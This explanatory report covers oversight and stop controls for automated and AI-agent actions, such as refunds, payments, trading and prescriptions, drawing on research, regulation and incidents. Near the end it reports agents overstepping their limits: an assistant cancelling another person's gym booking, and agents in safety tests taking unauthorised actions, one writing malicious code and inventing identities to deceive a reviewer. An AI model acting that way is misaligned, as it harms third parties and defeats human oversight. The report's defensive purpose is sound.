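Many computer systems can save an AI agent's state and return to it after a crash. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that this restores the agent's memory but not the outside world. If an agent pays a bill and is then restored to an earlier state, it has no record of the payment. It may pay again under a new reference number, which the company receiving the request won't recognise as a repeat. In their experiment, all ten trials with a restored state produced a duplicate action, and none of the ten trials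 without a restored state did.

An outsider who can cause a crash at the right moment could exploit this, and so could an employee who is allowed to rewind the agent. The employee might return it to a moment just after a manager approved something, then reuse the approval for another purpose. The remedy is to keep a record of completed payments and used approvals outside the state that the system restores, and to check that record before every irreversible action.

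Researchers have paid little attention to these problems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to AI agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 included any way of rolling back.

### Payment systems with and without reversal

European payment methods differ in how easily a payment can be undone. Card customers can often ask their bank to reverse a payment, and direct debits usually come with a right to a refund. With a credit transfer, in which the payer sends money directly to another account, the payer usually gets the money back only if the recipient cooperates or the bank agrees to bear the loss.

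The European Union's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), reports that fraud losses in 2024 were €2.2 billion for credit transfers and €1.3 billion for cards issued in the European Economic Area. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on transfers. According to Payment Expert (2025), they bore 38% of the losses on cards and 53% of those on direct debits and cash withdrawals combined.

The gap between transfers and cards is consistent with reversal rights protecting customers, but other differences contribute. Most of customers' losses on transfers came from scams in which the victim sent the money, and banks may refuse to refund a payment that the customer approved. The law and its interpretation also vary. According to PwC Legal, customers' share of card losses ranged from 12% to more than 87% between countries. The 53% figure is hard to interpret because it combines direct debits with cash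 transactions, which can't be reversed.

These figures also describe who bears the losses, which is separate from how much fraud there is. When a customer gets money back, a bank or shop may have to absorb the loss. Making the bank pay can still be useful, because it gives the bank a reason to prevent fraud, and the bank can see patterns across many accounts. But refunds may also make customers less careful and give dishonest ones a reason to report genuine payments as fraud.

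European Business Magazine's *Europe’s €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* reports that euro-area banks have had to complete instant transfers within ten seconds since October 2025, which cut the time for catching fraud from hours to seconds. It cites EBA assessments that instant transfers carry up to ten times the fraud risk of standard ones. Thieves probably prefer the faster method, so slowing it down might only move some of the fraud elsewhere. An organisation that pays by instant transfer should still apply any hold before sending the payment, because ten seconds is too short for anyone to review it.

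## Deciding which actions may run without review

Caps, hold periods and undo functions reduce what a pathway can cost, but they don't settle whether a person should also approve each action. A designer can take each row of the inventory through four questions:

1. Does the action change a rule, a limit or a safeguard? If so, a person should always decide, because an outsider who triggers it may be able to remove every other protection.
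2. How much could an outsider make the pathway do before someone stopped it? If the organisation couldn't afford that, it needs tighter limits or a person's approval.
3. Could a reviewer find out something, in time, that the system can't? If not, approval mostly adds delay.
4. Does automation save more than accidents and attacks are likely to cost?

If the answers remain uncertain, the organisation can start with full review and reduce it in stages.

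### Five criteria and a rule

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, offers a more detailed rule for AI systems that write, defend and test software. It uses five criteria:

- **Consequence:** how much harm the action does if it is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo it, and how quickly. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five.
- **Time available:** whether a competent person could review the action before it was too late.
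- **Independent checking:** whether anything other than the acting system can check the result.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an adversary can shape the inputs, or the action alters the safeguards themselves.

A second AI model may be a poor independent check, because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Ghanem measures this with a ratio, ρ:

ρ = checker's miss rate on the first model's own errors ÷ checker's miss rate on errors from elsewhere.

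Suppose a retailer's model wrongly approves ten claims a day, and a second model misses 10% of the false claims that staff plant as a test. If the two models' errors were independent (ρ = 1), the second model would miss one of the ten wrong approvals. If it misses 30% of them instead, ρ is 3 and three get through each day. Ordinary code that compares a claim with a delivery record doesn't share the models' blind spots, but it can check only what the record contains.

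The criteria determine the most freedom a system may have with an action.

| Level | What happens | When the rule permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The system acts, and people find out afterwards or not at all | The action is easy to undo, low in consequence, easy to check independently and hard for an adversary to influence |
| Bounded autonomy | The system acts within limits approved earlier. A person can stop it and later checks a sample | There is no time for review, and the action is easy to undo or to check. Alternatively, it meets all but one of the conditions for full autonomy |
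| Approval | The system prepares the action and a person approves it | The action has high consequences or is hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
| Advice | The system provides information, and a person decides and acts | The action is hard to check, and either has high consequences or is open to an adversary |

Some decisions stay with people whatever the ratings, including whether to change the limits, retrain a model or switch off a safeguard. Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no experiment. It also lets each organisation decide what counts as "high" or "low", so two careful designers could reach different answers.

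### Applying the rule to three actions

| | $40 refund | New bank details for a supplier | Isolating a suspect computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low for one refund | High, because later invoices may go to an impostor | Moderate, unless the computer runs something essential |
| Reversibility | Low once the money has gone | Low once an invoice has been paid | High, if staff have tested reconnecting it |
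| Time available | A day or more | Usually days | Minutes, if someone is stealing data |
| Independent check | Weak, because nobody sees the parcel | Good, by phoning a number already on file | Partial, from other records of network activity |
| Adversary can shape the inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | A person decides | A person approves | The system acts within limits |

Changes to suppliers' bank details are the easiest case. Suppliers rarely change banks, so phoning them each time takes little time, and the employee who calls can get information that isn't available to the system. Ghanem recommends that reviewers form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, so the employee should phone the supplier before the system displays one.

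Waiting for approval to isolate the suspect computer may let a thief finish copying data. Ghanem requires a person to approve isolating a computer unless automatic restoration exists and has been tested. The system should not isolate by itself any computer that the business can't do without, such as the one that processes card payments.

The rule is an awkward fit for the refund. A person would have to review all 500 a day, because the payment is hard to undo, the damage is hard to check and the customer writes the claim. Ghanem accepts elsewhere in the article that high volume can justify more autonomy, but the rule includes neither volume nor the cost of review. It suits actions whose harm is hard to measure in money. A false refund costs only money, and a daily cap limits how much, so the retailer can compare that loss directly with the cost of preventing it.

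### Why past error rates mislead

Suppose the retailer's records show that its system wrongly approves one claim in 1,000. At 500 claims a day, averaging $40 each, these mistakes cost about $20 a day. But that error rate comes from customers who weren't trying to cause mistakes. Someone who discovers which kind of claim gets wrongly approved can submit only that kind, and the loss can then reach the retailer's cap of $30,000 a day, 1,500 times as much.

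Past errors are still a reasonable guide to future accidents. Automation is worthwhile if

yearly saving > (accidents × average cost of an accident) + (attacks × largest loss per attack),

with accidents and attacks both counted per year. Past records supply the accident figures, and the pathway's limits determine the largest loss. The number of attacks is the hard part, because one success may bring many imitators. It is easier to work out how many attacks would cancel the saving, and then judge whether that many are plausible.

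### The retailer's break-even

Paying refunds without review saves the retailer 500 × $6 = $3,000 a day, or $1,095,000 a year. With the cap and a two-day response, a successful attack costs at most $60,000:

$1,095,000 ÷ $60,000 = 18.25.

Automation therefore pays for itself as long as there are no more than about 18 successful attacks a year. Ordinary mistakes costing $20 a day add only $7,300 a year, which doesn't change that conclusion.

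Without the cap, an attack could cost $4 million, which is more than three and a half years' savings. If such an attack came once every four years, it would cost an average of $1 million a year, slightly less than automation saves. But an attack in the first year could bankrupt the retailer, because it would not yet have saved enough to cover the loss. An organisation should therefore check that it could survive the largest loss, as well as compare average costs and savings.

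The calculation assumes that human review would have prevented the whole loss. If staff would have caught only half the false claims, automation adds $30,000 to the cost of each attack, and the break-even point rises to about 36 attacks a year.

It also assumes that somebody notices the attack within two days. A patient attacker could stay below the cap indefinitely. Genuine refunds average $20,000 a day, which usually leaves about $10,000 of the cap free, and an attacker who took all of it every day would collect $3.65 million a year. Much less would cancel the saving from skipping review. If 88 of 588 daily claims were false, at $40 each, they would cost about $3,500 a day, the same as reviewing all 588. Total refunds would still be about $23,500 a day, so the cap would never stop them. The managers therefore also need an alarm for a small but lasting rise in refunds.

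The retailer can use the same arithmetic to decide which claims to review. A $6 review of a $40 refund is worth its cost only if more than 15% of such claims are false, even if staff catch every false claim. For a $200 refund, the threshold is 3%. The retailer could reasonably pay small refunds automatically and have staff check the largest.

### What human reviewers catch

A person can notice things that no rule covers, such as 20 customers sending the same photograph of a broken lamp. Critics of routine approval answer that people stop looking after enough harmless requests, as the Citigroup trader did with a list of 711 alerts. Recent measurements support both views.

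Human approval did better in an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which studied actions by an AI agent that went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve each action refused about 60% of the overreaching ones, letting through 96 of 238. Another group wrote standing rules in advance. In the initial sample of 94 people, those rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the gap is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 10 to 40 points). Still, it suggests that people sometimes recognise a bad action when they see it, even if they would not have thought to forbid it.

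Human reviewers did much worse in Anthropic's test of Claude Code. Hyrax, a developer site, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the company's automatic reviewer caught 89%. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a full comparison would also need to count the harmless commands that each wrongly blocked. If the results are roughly right, though, adding human review to the automatic check achieves very little, since the two together would catch about 90.5% even if their mistakes were unrelated.

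Two differences between the experiments could explain the gap. An action outside the assigned task may be easier to recognise than a dangerous line of code, and participants in a short study may pay more attention than programmers in the middle of a long session.

Fatigue also seems to affect reviewers over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined across 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code written by AI agents. Some of the rise in approval could be justified, since the agents may have improved or reviewers may have learned which ones to trust.

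Even attentive, careful reviewers may give different answers to the same request. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Approval requests can also omit information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Because these were all reports of failures, they don't show how often review prevented one.

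#### Using reviewers where they can help

According to Hyrax, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans they see. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, not safety. Plans arrive less often than individual requests and show the whole job, so people have more reason to read them.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, recommend placing approvals just before actions that are consequential and hard to undo, or that affect someone other than the user. A request that appears after a payment has gone out can't prevent it. Of the 63 public papers and documents on AI agents and similar systems that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only six clearly showed where such approvals occur.

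For frequent, low-value actions, checking a sample afterwards may work better than approving each one. Ghanem expects this at high volume, but presents it as a hypothesis that needs testing. Suppose attackers send the retailer 150 false claims in a day, and staff investigate a random 10% of all refunds after payment. If staff recognise half of the false claims they examine, they will find about seven or eight, which is enough to suggest an attack. On an ordinary day, checking the sample costs $300, compared with $3,000 for reviewing every refund. Sampling doesn't recover money already paid, so it suits pathways with a cap or a hold period, but not changes to suppliers' bank details.

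### Reducing review in stages

Full review at the start lets an organisation gather evidence before it gives a system more freedom. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot of this kind with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, then the app scores the acne, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin.

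| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Before any prescription goes out |
| 2 | Next 400 | Every case, weekly, after the prescription goes out |
| 3 | All later patients | At least 10% of prescriptions, monthly |

Two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To reach the next stage, the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy or severe acne that requires it to refuse or involve a doctor. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the company must meet its benchmarks and obtain the state's approval before each reduction in oversight; reaching a number of patients is not enough. The company must report a serious injury or system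 failure within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to physicians for approval.

The requirement on hard stops is strict, but a small trial can't prove much about rare cases. If ten of the first 100 patients had a condition that should trigger a hard stop and the app caught all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it caught all 50 such patients among the first 500, that upper limit would fall to about 6%. The evidence also has to cover the kind of action being permitted. An earlier Utah pilot let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, but the Utah Office of AI Policy later changed this to 250 within each group of medicines, so a good record with one group no longer counts towards lighter review of another.

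Critics doubt that review should be reduced at all. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising alone should meet the same high standards as people, and that he doesn't think they can. In a letter about Utah's earlier pilots, the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review was becoming "episodic rather than continuous". Utah responds to such concerns by limiting what it will test. It is less willing to allow a trial when an error would do more harm or be harder to undo, and it has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot. Acne creams are a sensible place to start by that standard, but success with them would provide little evidence about riskier drugs.

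The retailer could follow a similar path. Its system could first judge old claims whose outcomes staff already know, then judge new ones alongside staff without paying any refunds. After that, it could pay refunds of up to $40 under a small daily cap, while staff check a sample. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, found that developers rarely complete such a sequence. Of 22 AI systems for running online services, only two could change anything, and neither had been tested in a controlled comparison of results in live use.

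Stages reveal accidents better than attacks, because an attacker can behave well until review becomes lighter. Utah publishes its agreements, so anyone can learn when review will ease, and the thieves who robbed Drift prepared for six months. The retailer should therefore include simulated attacks in each stage. It should also set the final cap at a loss it can afford, however well the trial went, and return to full review automatically if refunds stay unusually high for several days.

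## Stopping a pathway and testing that the safeguards work

When an alarm suggests an attack, somebody has to be able to shut the pathway down. A stop control is a means of halting a pathway at once, outside the control of the system it halts. It has to do four things:

1. **Halt new actions.** The hypothetical retailer's system stops approving claims.
2. **Cancel pending actions.** Refunds on hold, scheduled payments and orders waiting at an exchange can still go through after the program that created them has stopped.
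3. **Withdraw the authority.** The retailer's bank stops accepting payment instructions from the refund system. Otherwise a forgotten second copy of the program, or a thief with its password, could carry on paying.
4. **Leave the system in a state chosen beforehand.** New claims could go to staff, for example, or wait in a queue while customers get a message about the delay.

The right state to leave a system in after stopping a pathway isn't always obvious. If staff switch off a firewall's automatic blocking, keeping the existing blocks leaves any wrongly blocked partner cut off, but lifting them may let a real attacker back in. A trading firm that stops between a purchase and the matching sale may be left with shares it never meant to keep. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) therefore requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to shut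 down without disrupting the market, and to have a plan for the orders and positions left over.

### Who should be able to stop a pathway

Someone with access to the stop control should be on duty whenever the pathway is running, and should not need permission to use it from anyone who profits from keeping the pathway going. Under the EU regulation, a trading firm's compliance staff must either have direct access to the stop control or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

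Restarting should be harder than stopping. The retailer could let one employee stop refunds but require two to restart them. Similarly, the EU regulation requires an automated trading system to switch itself off after running a strategy a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee re-enables it.

The stop control must not depend on the system it stops. If the only off switch is a page in the refund program, a flood of claims could make that page too slow to load, and an intruder in the program could disable the switch. The retailer should be able to stop payments at the bank, using a separate login or a telephone number that staff keep on paper.

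#### How outsiders could abuse it

An outsider who gains access to the stop control can cause an outage, as strangers did with Poland's trains. A stolen password or even a convincing phone call could be enough to get that access. Automatic stops are even easier to abuse. If the refund system shuts down when claims reach three times the usual number, anyone who can submit 1,000 extra claims in a day can shut it down.

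For the retailer, a false stop costs about $3,000 a day, because staff have to review the 500 genuine refunds. Ignoring a real attack costs up to $30,000 for each further day. By the formula used earlier for emergency stops, staff should stop the pathway if the chance of a real attack is more than

$3,000 ÷ ($3,000 + $30,000) ≈ 9%.

Staff should therefore act on fairly weak evidence. But an outsider who provoked a stop every day would wipe out everything the retailer saves by not reviewing refunds. Partial stops reduce this problem. If the suspicious claims all come from accounts less than 90 days old, staff can stop refunds to those accounts and keep paying everyone else.

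### How long Citigroup took to stop

Time to stop is the time between the first wrong action and the last wrong action that takes effect. People need time to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the stop. It helps to measure these delays separately because each has a different remedy. The regulators' notices on Citigroup's accidental $444 billion order give an unusually detailed timeline.

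| Time on 2 May 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors the firm's own automated orders hands over to another desk because its staff are on leave |
| 08:56:40 | The selling program starts work. Within six seconds it generates 284 alerts, each about an order larger than $25 million |
| 09:07 | The trader, checking a colleague's entry, sees a large and growing position in the wrong direction |
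| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order |
| 09:31 | A separate monitoring team emails the covering desk |
| About four hours later | Having had no reply, the team follows up |

The trader took about ten minutes to notice the mistake and another three and a half to find and cancel the order. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares in that time, about $100 million a minute. If the pace was steady, it sold about $350 million of them after the trader had noticed the mistake.

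The monitors would have taken much longer. If the 09:31 email had been the first warning, and cancelling had again taken three and a half minutes, the program would have run for nearly 38 minutes and, at the same pace, sold about $3.8 billion. Other controls might have suspended more of the orders by then. But this estimate also assumes that somebody would have acted on the email at once, when in fact nobody answered it.

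#### Why the alerts didn't help

The covering desk normally looked after outside clients' orders. According to the FCA, the desk's staff noticed the market falling, phoned the firm's trading desks and searched the news for a cause. They did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about their own firm's orders.

The separate team received too little information because its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts that the selling program sent as it suspended orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the team's warning therefore left out most of the value involved.

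In Citigroup's earlier accident, in 2018, the monitoring software did not rank alerts by the size of the order or show which orders belonged together, so staff worked through them one after another. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports that Knight Capital's system sent 97 automated emails about an error before the market opened on the day of its losses. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such emails when they arrived.

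The EU regulation requires alerts within five seconds of the event. Citigroup's alerts were fast enough, but its monitors needed one prominent alarm showing the total value of the orders, and the power to stop those orders without waiting for another desk to answer.

### Putting time to stop into the estimate of loss

Any estimate of a pathway's largest loss needs a figure for time to stop:

largest loss = the most the limits allow during the time to stop + pending actions that nobody can cancel.

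The earlier calculations assumed that the retailer would need two days, so a $30,000 daily cap gave a loss of $60,000. The number of days should come from rehearsals and be close to the slowest result, because an attacker may choose a weekend, or the problem may arise on a public holiday, as it did in Citigroup's accident.

Stopping a pathway sooner doesn't always reduce the loss. Attackers who submit 10,000 claims a day can use up the retailer's $30,000 daily cap in about 22 minutes, so they get the full amount whether staff stop the pathway after one hour or after 20. The retailer also needs a limit over a shorter period for a faster response to help. If it could pay at most $3,000 in any hour, an attack stopped within two hours would cost no more than $6,000. Genuine refunds average about $830 an hour, so that limit would leave room for busy periods.

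### A test plan

A test needs a pass criterion written down before the test starts, because people otherwise tend to accept whatever result they get. The table applies six tests to the retailer, with examples of times its managers might choose.

| Test | What the testers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| False triggers through every input | Send false claims using each trigger input in the inventory, including emails with hidden instructions and missing delivery records | No payment goes to anyone but the buyer or exceeds the price paid, and every claim appears in the figures that staff monitor |
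| Many small actions just under a limit | Submit 1,000 claims of $199 from different accounts, some at the same moment | The system pays no more than 150 in any 24 hours, and staff get an alarm within 15 minutes |
| A full limit | Use up the daily cap, then submit one more valid claim | The system doesn't pay, the claim joins a queue and the customer gets an explanation |
| An expired approval | Set the refund rule's expiry date to yesterday | The system pays nothing automatically, and claims go to staff |
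| A rehearsed stop | Tell the person on duty to stop refunds while the refund program is frozen | The last payment leaves within ten minutes, no held refund goes out, and the bank rejects a new payment instruction |
| A timed reversal | Approve 20 false refunds, then have staff undo them before the hold ends | Staff cancel all 20 within an hour, along with any stock orders they set off |

The first test can only check that false claims stay within the limits and that staff can see them, because the system has no way of knowing whether a lamp is broken and so can't reject every false claim. For a pathway with better evidence, such as a change to a supplier's bank details, the test should require that no false request gets through.

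The third test should also cover missing data. Testers can disconnect the system from its record of that day's payments and check that it stops paying.

Reversal needs its own test because people often assume it will work. SC Media reports that a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him, and then could not undo it. A test of who could cancel reservations would have shown that anyone could cancel anyone else's place, and a reversal test would have shown that the person or program cancelling a place could not restore it.

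Most of these tests should run on a copy of the system with a dummy bank account. The rehearsed stop should also be done on the live system, at a quiet hour, because the copy has different passwords and probably different staff watching it. The people on duty shouldn't know the date in advance.

Rehearsals can't prove that a stop is reliable. At four rehearsals a year, 30 successes in a row would take seven and a half years, and the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. The retailer can test the automatic parts every night, which gives much better evidence about them. It should also have a second way to stop payments in case the first fails.

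### Why Citigroup's tests missed the fault

Citigroup tested its trading software one system at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised the bank for not testing how an order moved through several systems and out to an exchange.

Many of the individual parts worked as designed, including the existing hard limits, the program that divided up the order and the controls that suspended parts of it, but the gaps became serious in combination.

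For an end-to-end test, Citigroup could have built a copy of the whole chain with a simulated exchange at the end. A tester would enter an absurdly large order with the price feed disconnected, dismiss every warning that allowed it, and wait to see what reached the exchange and who responded. If the copy behaved as the real systems did in May 2022, the test would have shown that

- orders worth $189 billion reached the selling program,
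- the warning about the total could not display the total,
- the monitoring software hid nearly all the suspension alerts, and
- the staff on duty did not stop the order.

The last result would have required the real monitoring staff to take part, preferably while another desk covered for them. The main fault would have been easy to fix. Eleven days after the accident, Citigroup added a hard limit of $4 billion on the total value of an order.

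An end-to-end test finds only the faults that its conditions expose. If the price feed had been working and the testers had been careful, someone would probably have noticed the size of the order and cancelled it. Testers should repeat the test with different things missing or broken, such as a data feed, the usual staff or, as at Knight, an update on one server.

### What the rules require of trading firms

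The EU regulation requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, and to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, explains that a firm can combine switches with written procedures instead of connecting a single button to every system, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders, or any group of them, at once.

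Firms must also assess themselves every year. Risk management staff write a report on the firm's algorithms, controls and emergency plans, internal auditors check it if the firm has them, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. As part of this assessment, the firm tests its systems with double the peak number of messages and double the peak trading volume of the previous six months. This test is useful for checking how the systems handle sudden surges, but it would not detect an attacker who stays just below every limit.

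The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten trading firms in the UK carried out their assessments. Most firms understood the requirements, and the assessments had improved since a 2018 review. But some firms left parts of the rules out of their assessments, and some tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions. The better firms added each new period of market stress to their tests soon after it occurred.

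In February, ESMA (2026) published further guidance for national regulators on subjects including testing and limits on orders. The guidance is not binding, but in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what regulators expect.

The US market access rule requires brokers to review how effective their controls are at least once a year and to document the review. The chief executive must also certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Knight certified only that it had processes for complying, which the SEC did not accept as equivalent.

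The American rule does not mention a stop control, but according to WilmerHale, the SEC charged Knight under it with having no way to halt a system that was behaving abnormally and no procedures to guide staff during a serious incident. FINRA still finds brokers whose annual review records don't list the systems, controls and limits they examined. FINRA also recommends checking that hard limits block orders, using test cases such as a large order for a rarely traded share.

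A yearly review can come too late to catch a new fault. Knight lost its money because of a software update, so the relevant tests should also run after every change to a pathway. The EU regulation requires firms to test before any substantial update.

### Stopping AI agents in the middle of a task

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* quotes him as writing that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model partway through a task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* explains that the brake should work even if the model doesn't detect its mistake, and that the controls on what an agent may do should be outside the model. Nadella set out these principles without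 reporting any tests of a working brake.

The Hindustan Times reported, citing four unnamed sources, that American banks were reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a faulty or hijacked agent from other systems and identify any processes it has created. Finding these processes matters because stopping an agent may not stop a program it started earlier. The banks were also looking for ways to detect an agent using an employee's login, since withdrawing the agent's own permissions would not affect that login.

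The person deciding whether to stop an agent should rely on records that the agent cannot alter, rather than on the agent's own account of its work. SC Media reports that agents in safety tests by Britain's AI Security Institute took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it.

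Stopping an agent can also leave work half done. The stop procedure should specify which jobs to finish and which to undo, and staff need a list of the steps the agent has completed. For larger tasks, the organisation needs another way to do the work. One source said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. If a bank has no backup for an agent that its fraud checks depend on, staff may hesitate to stop the agent even when they suspect someone has taken control of it.
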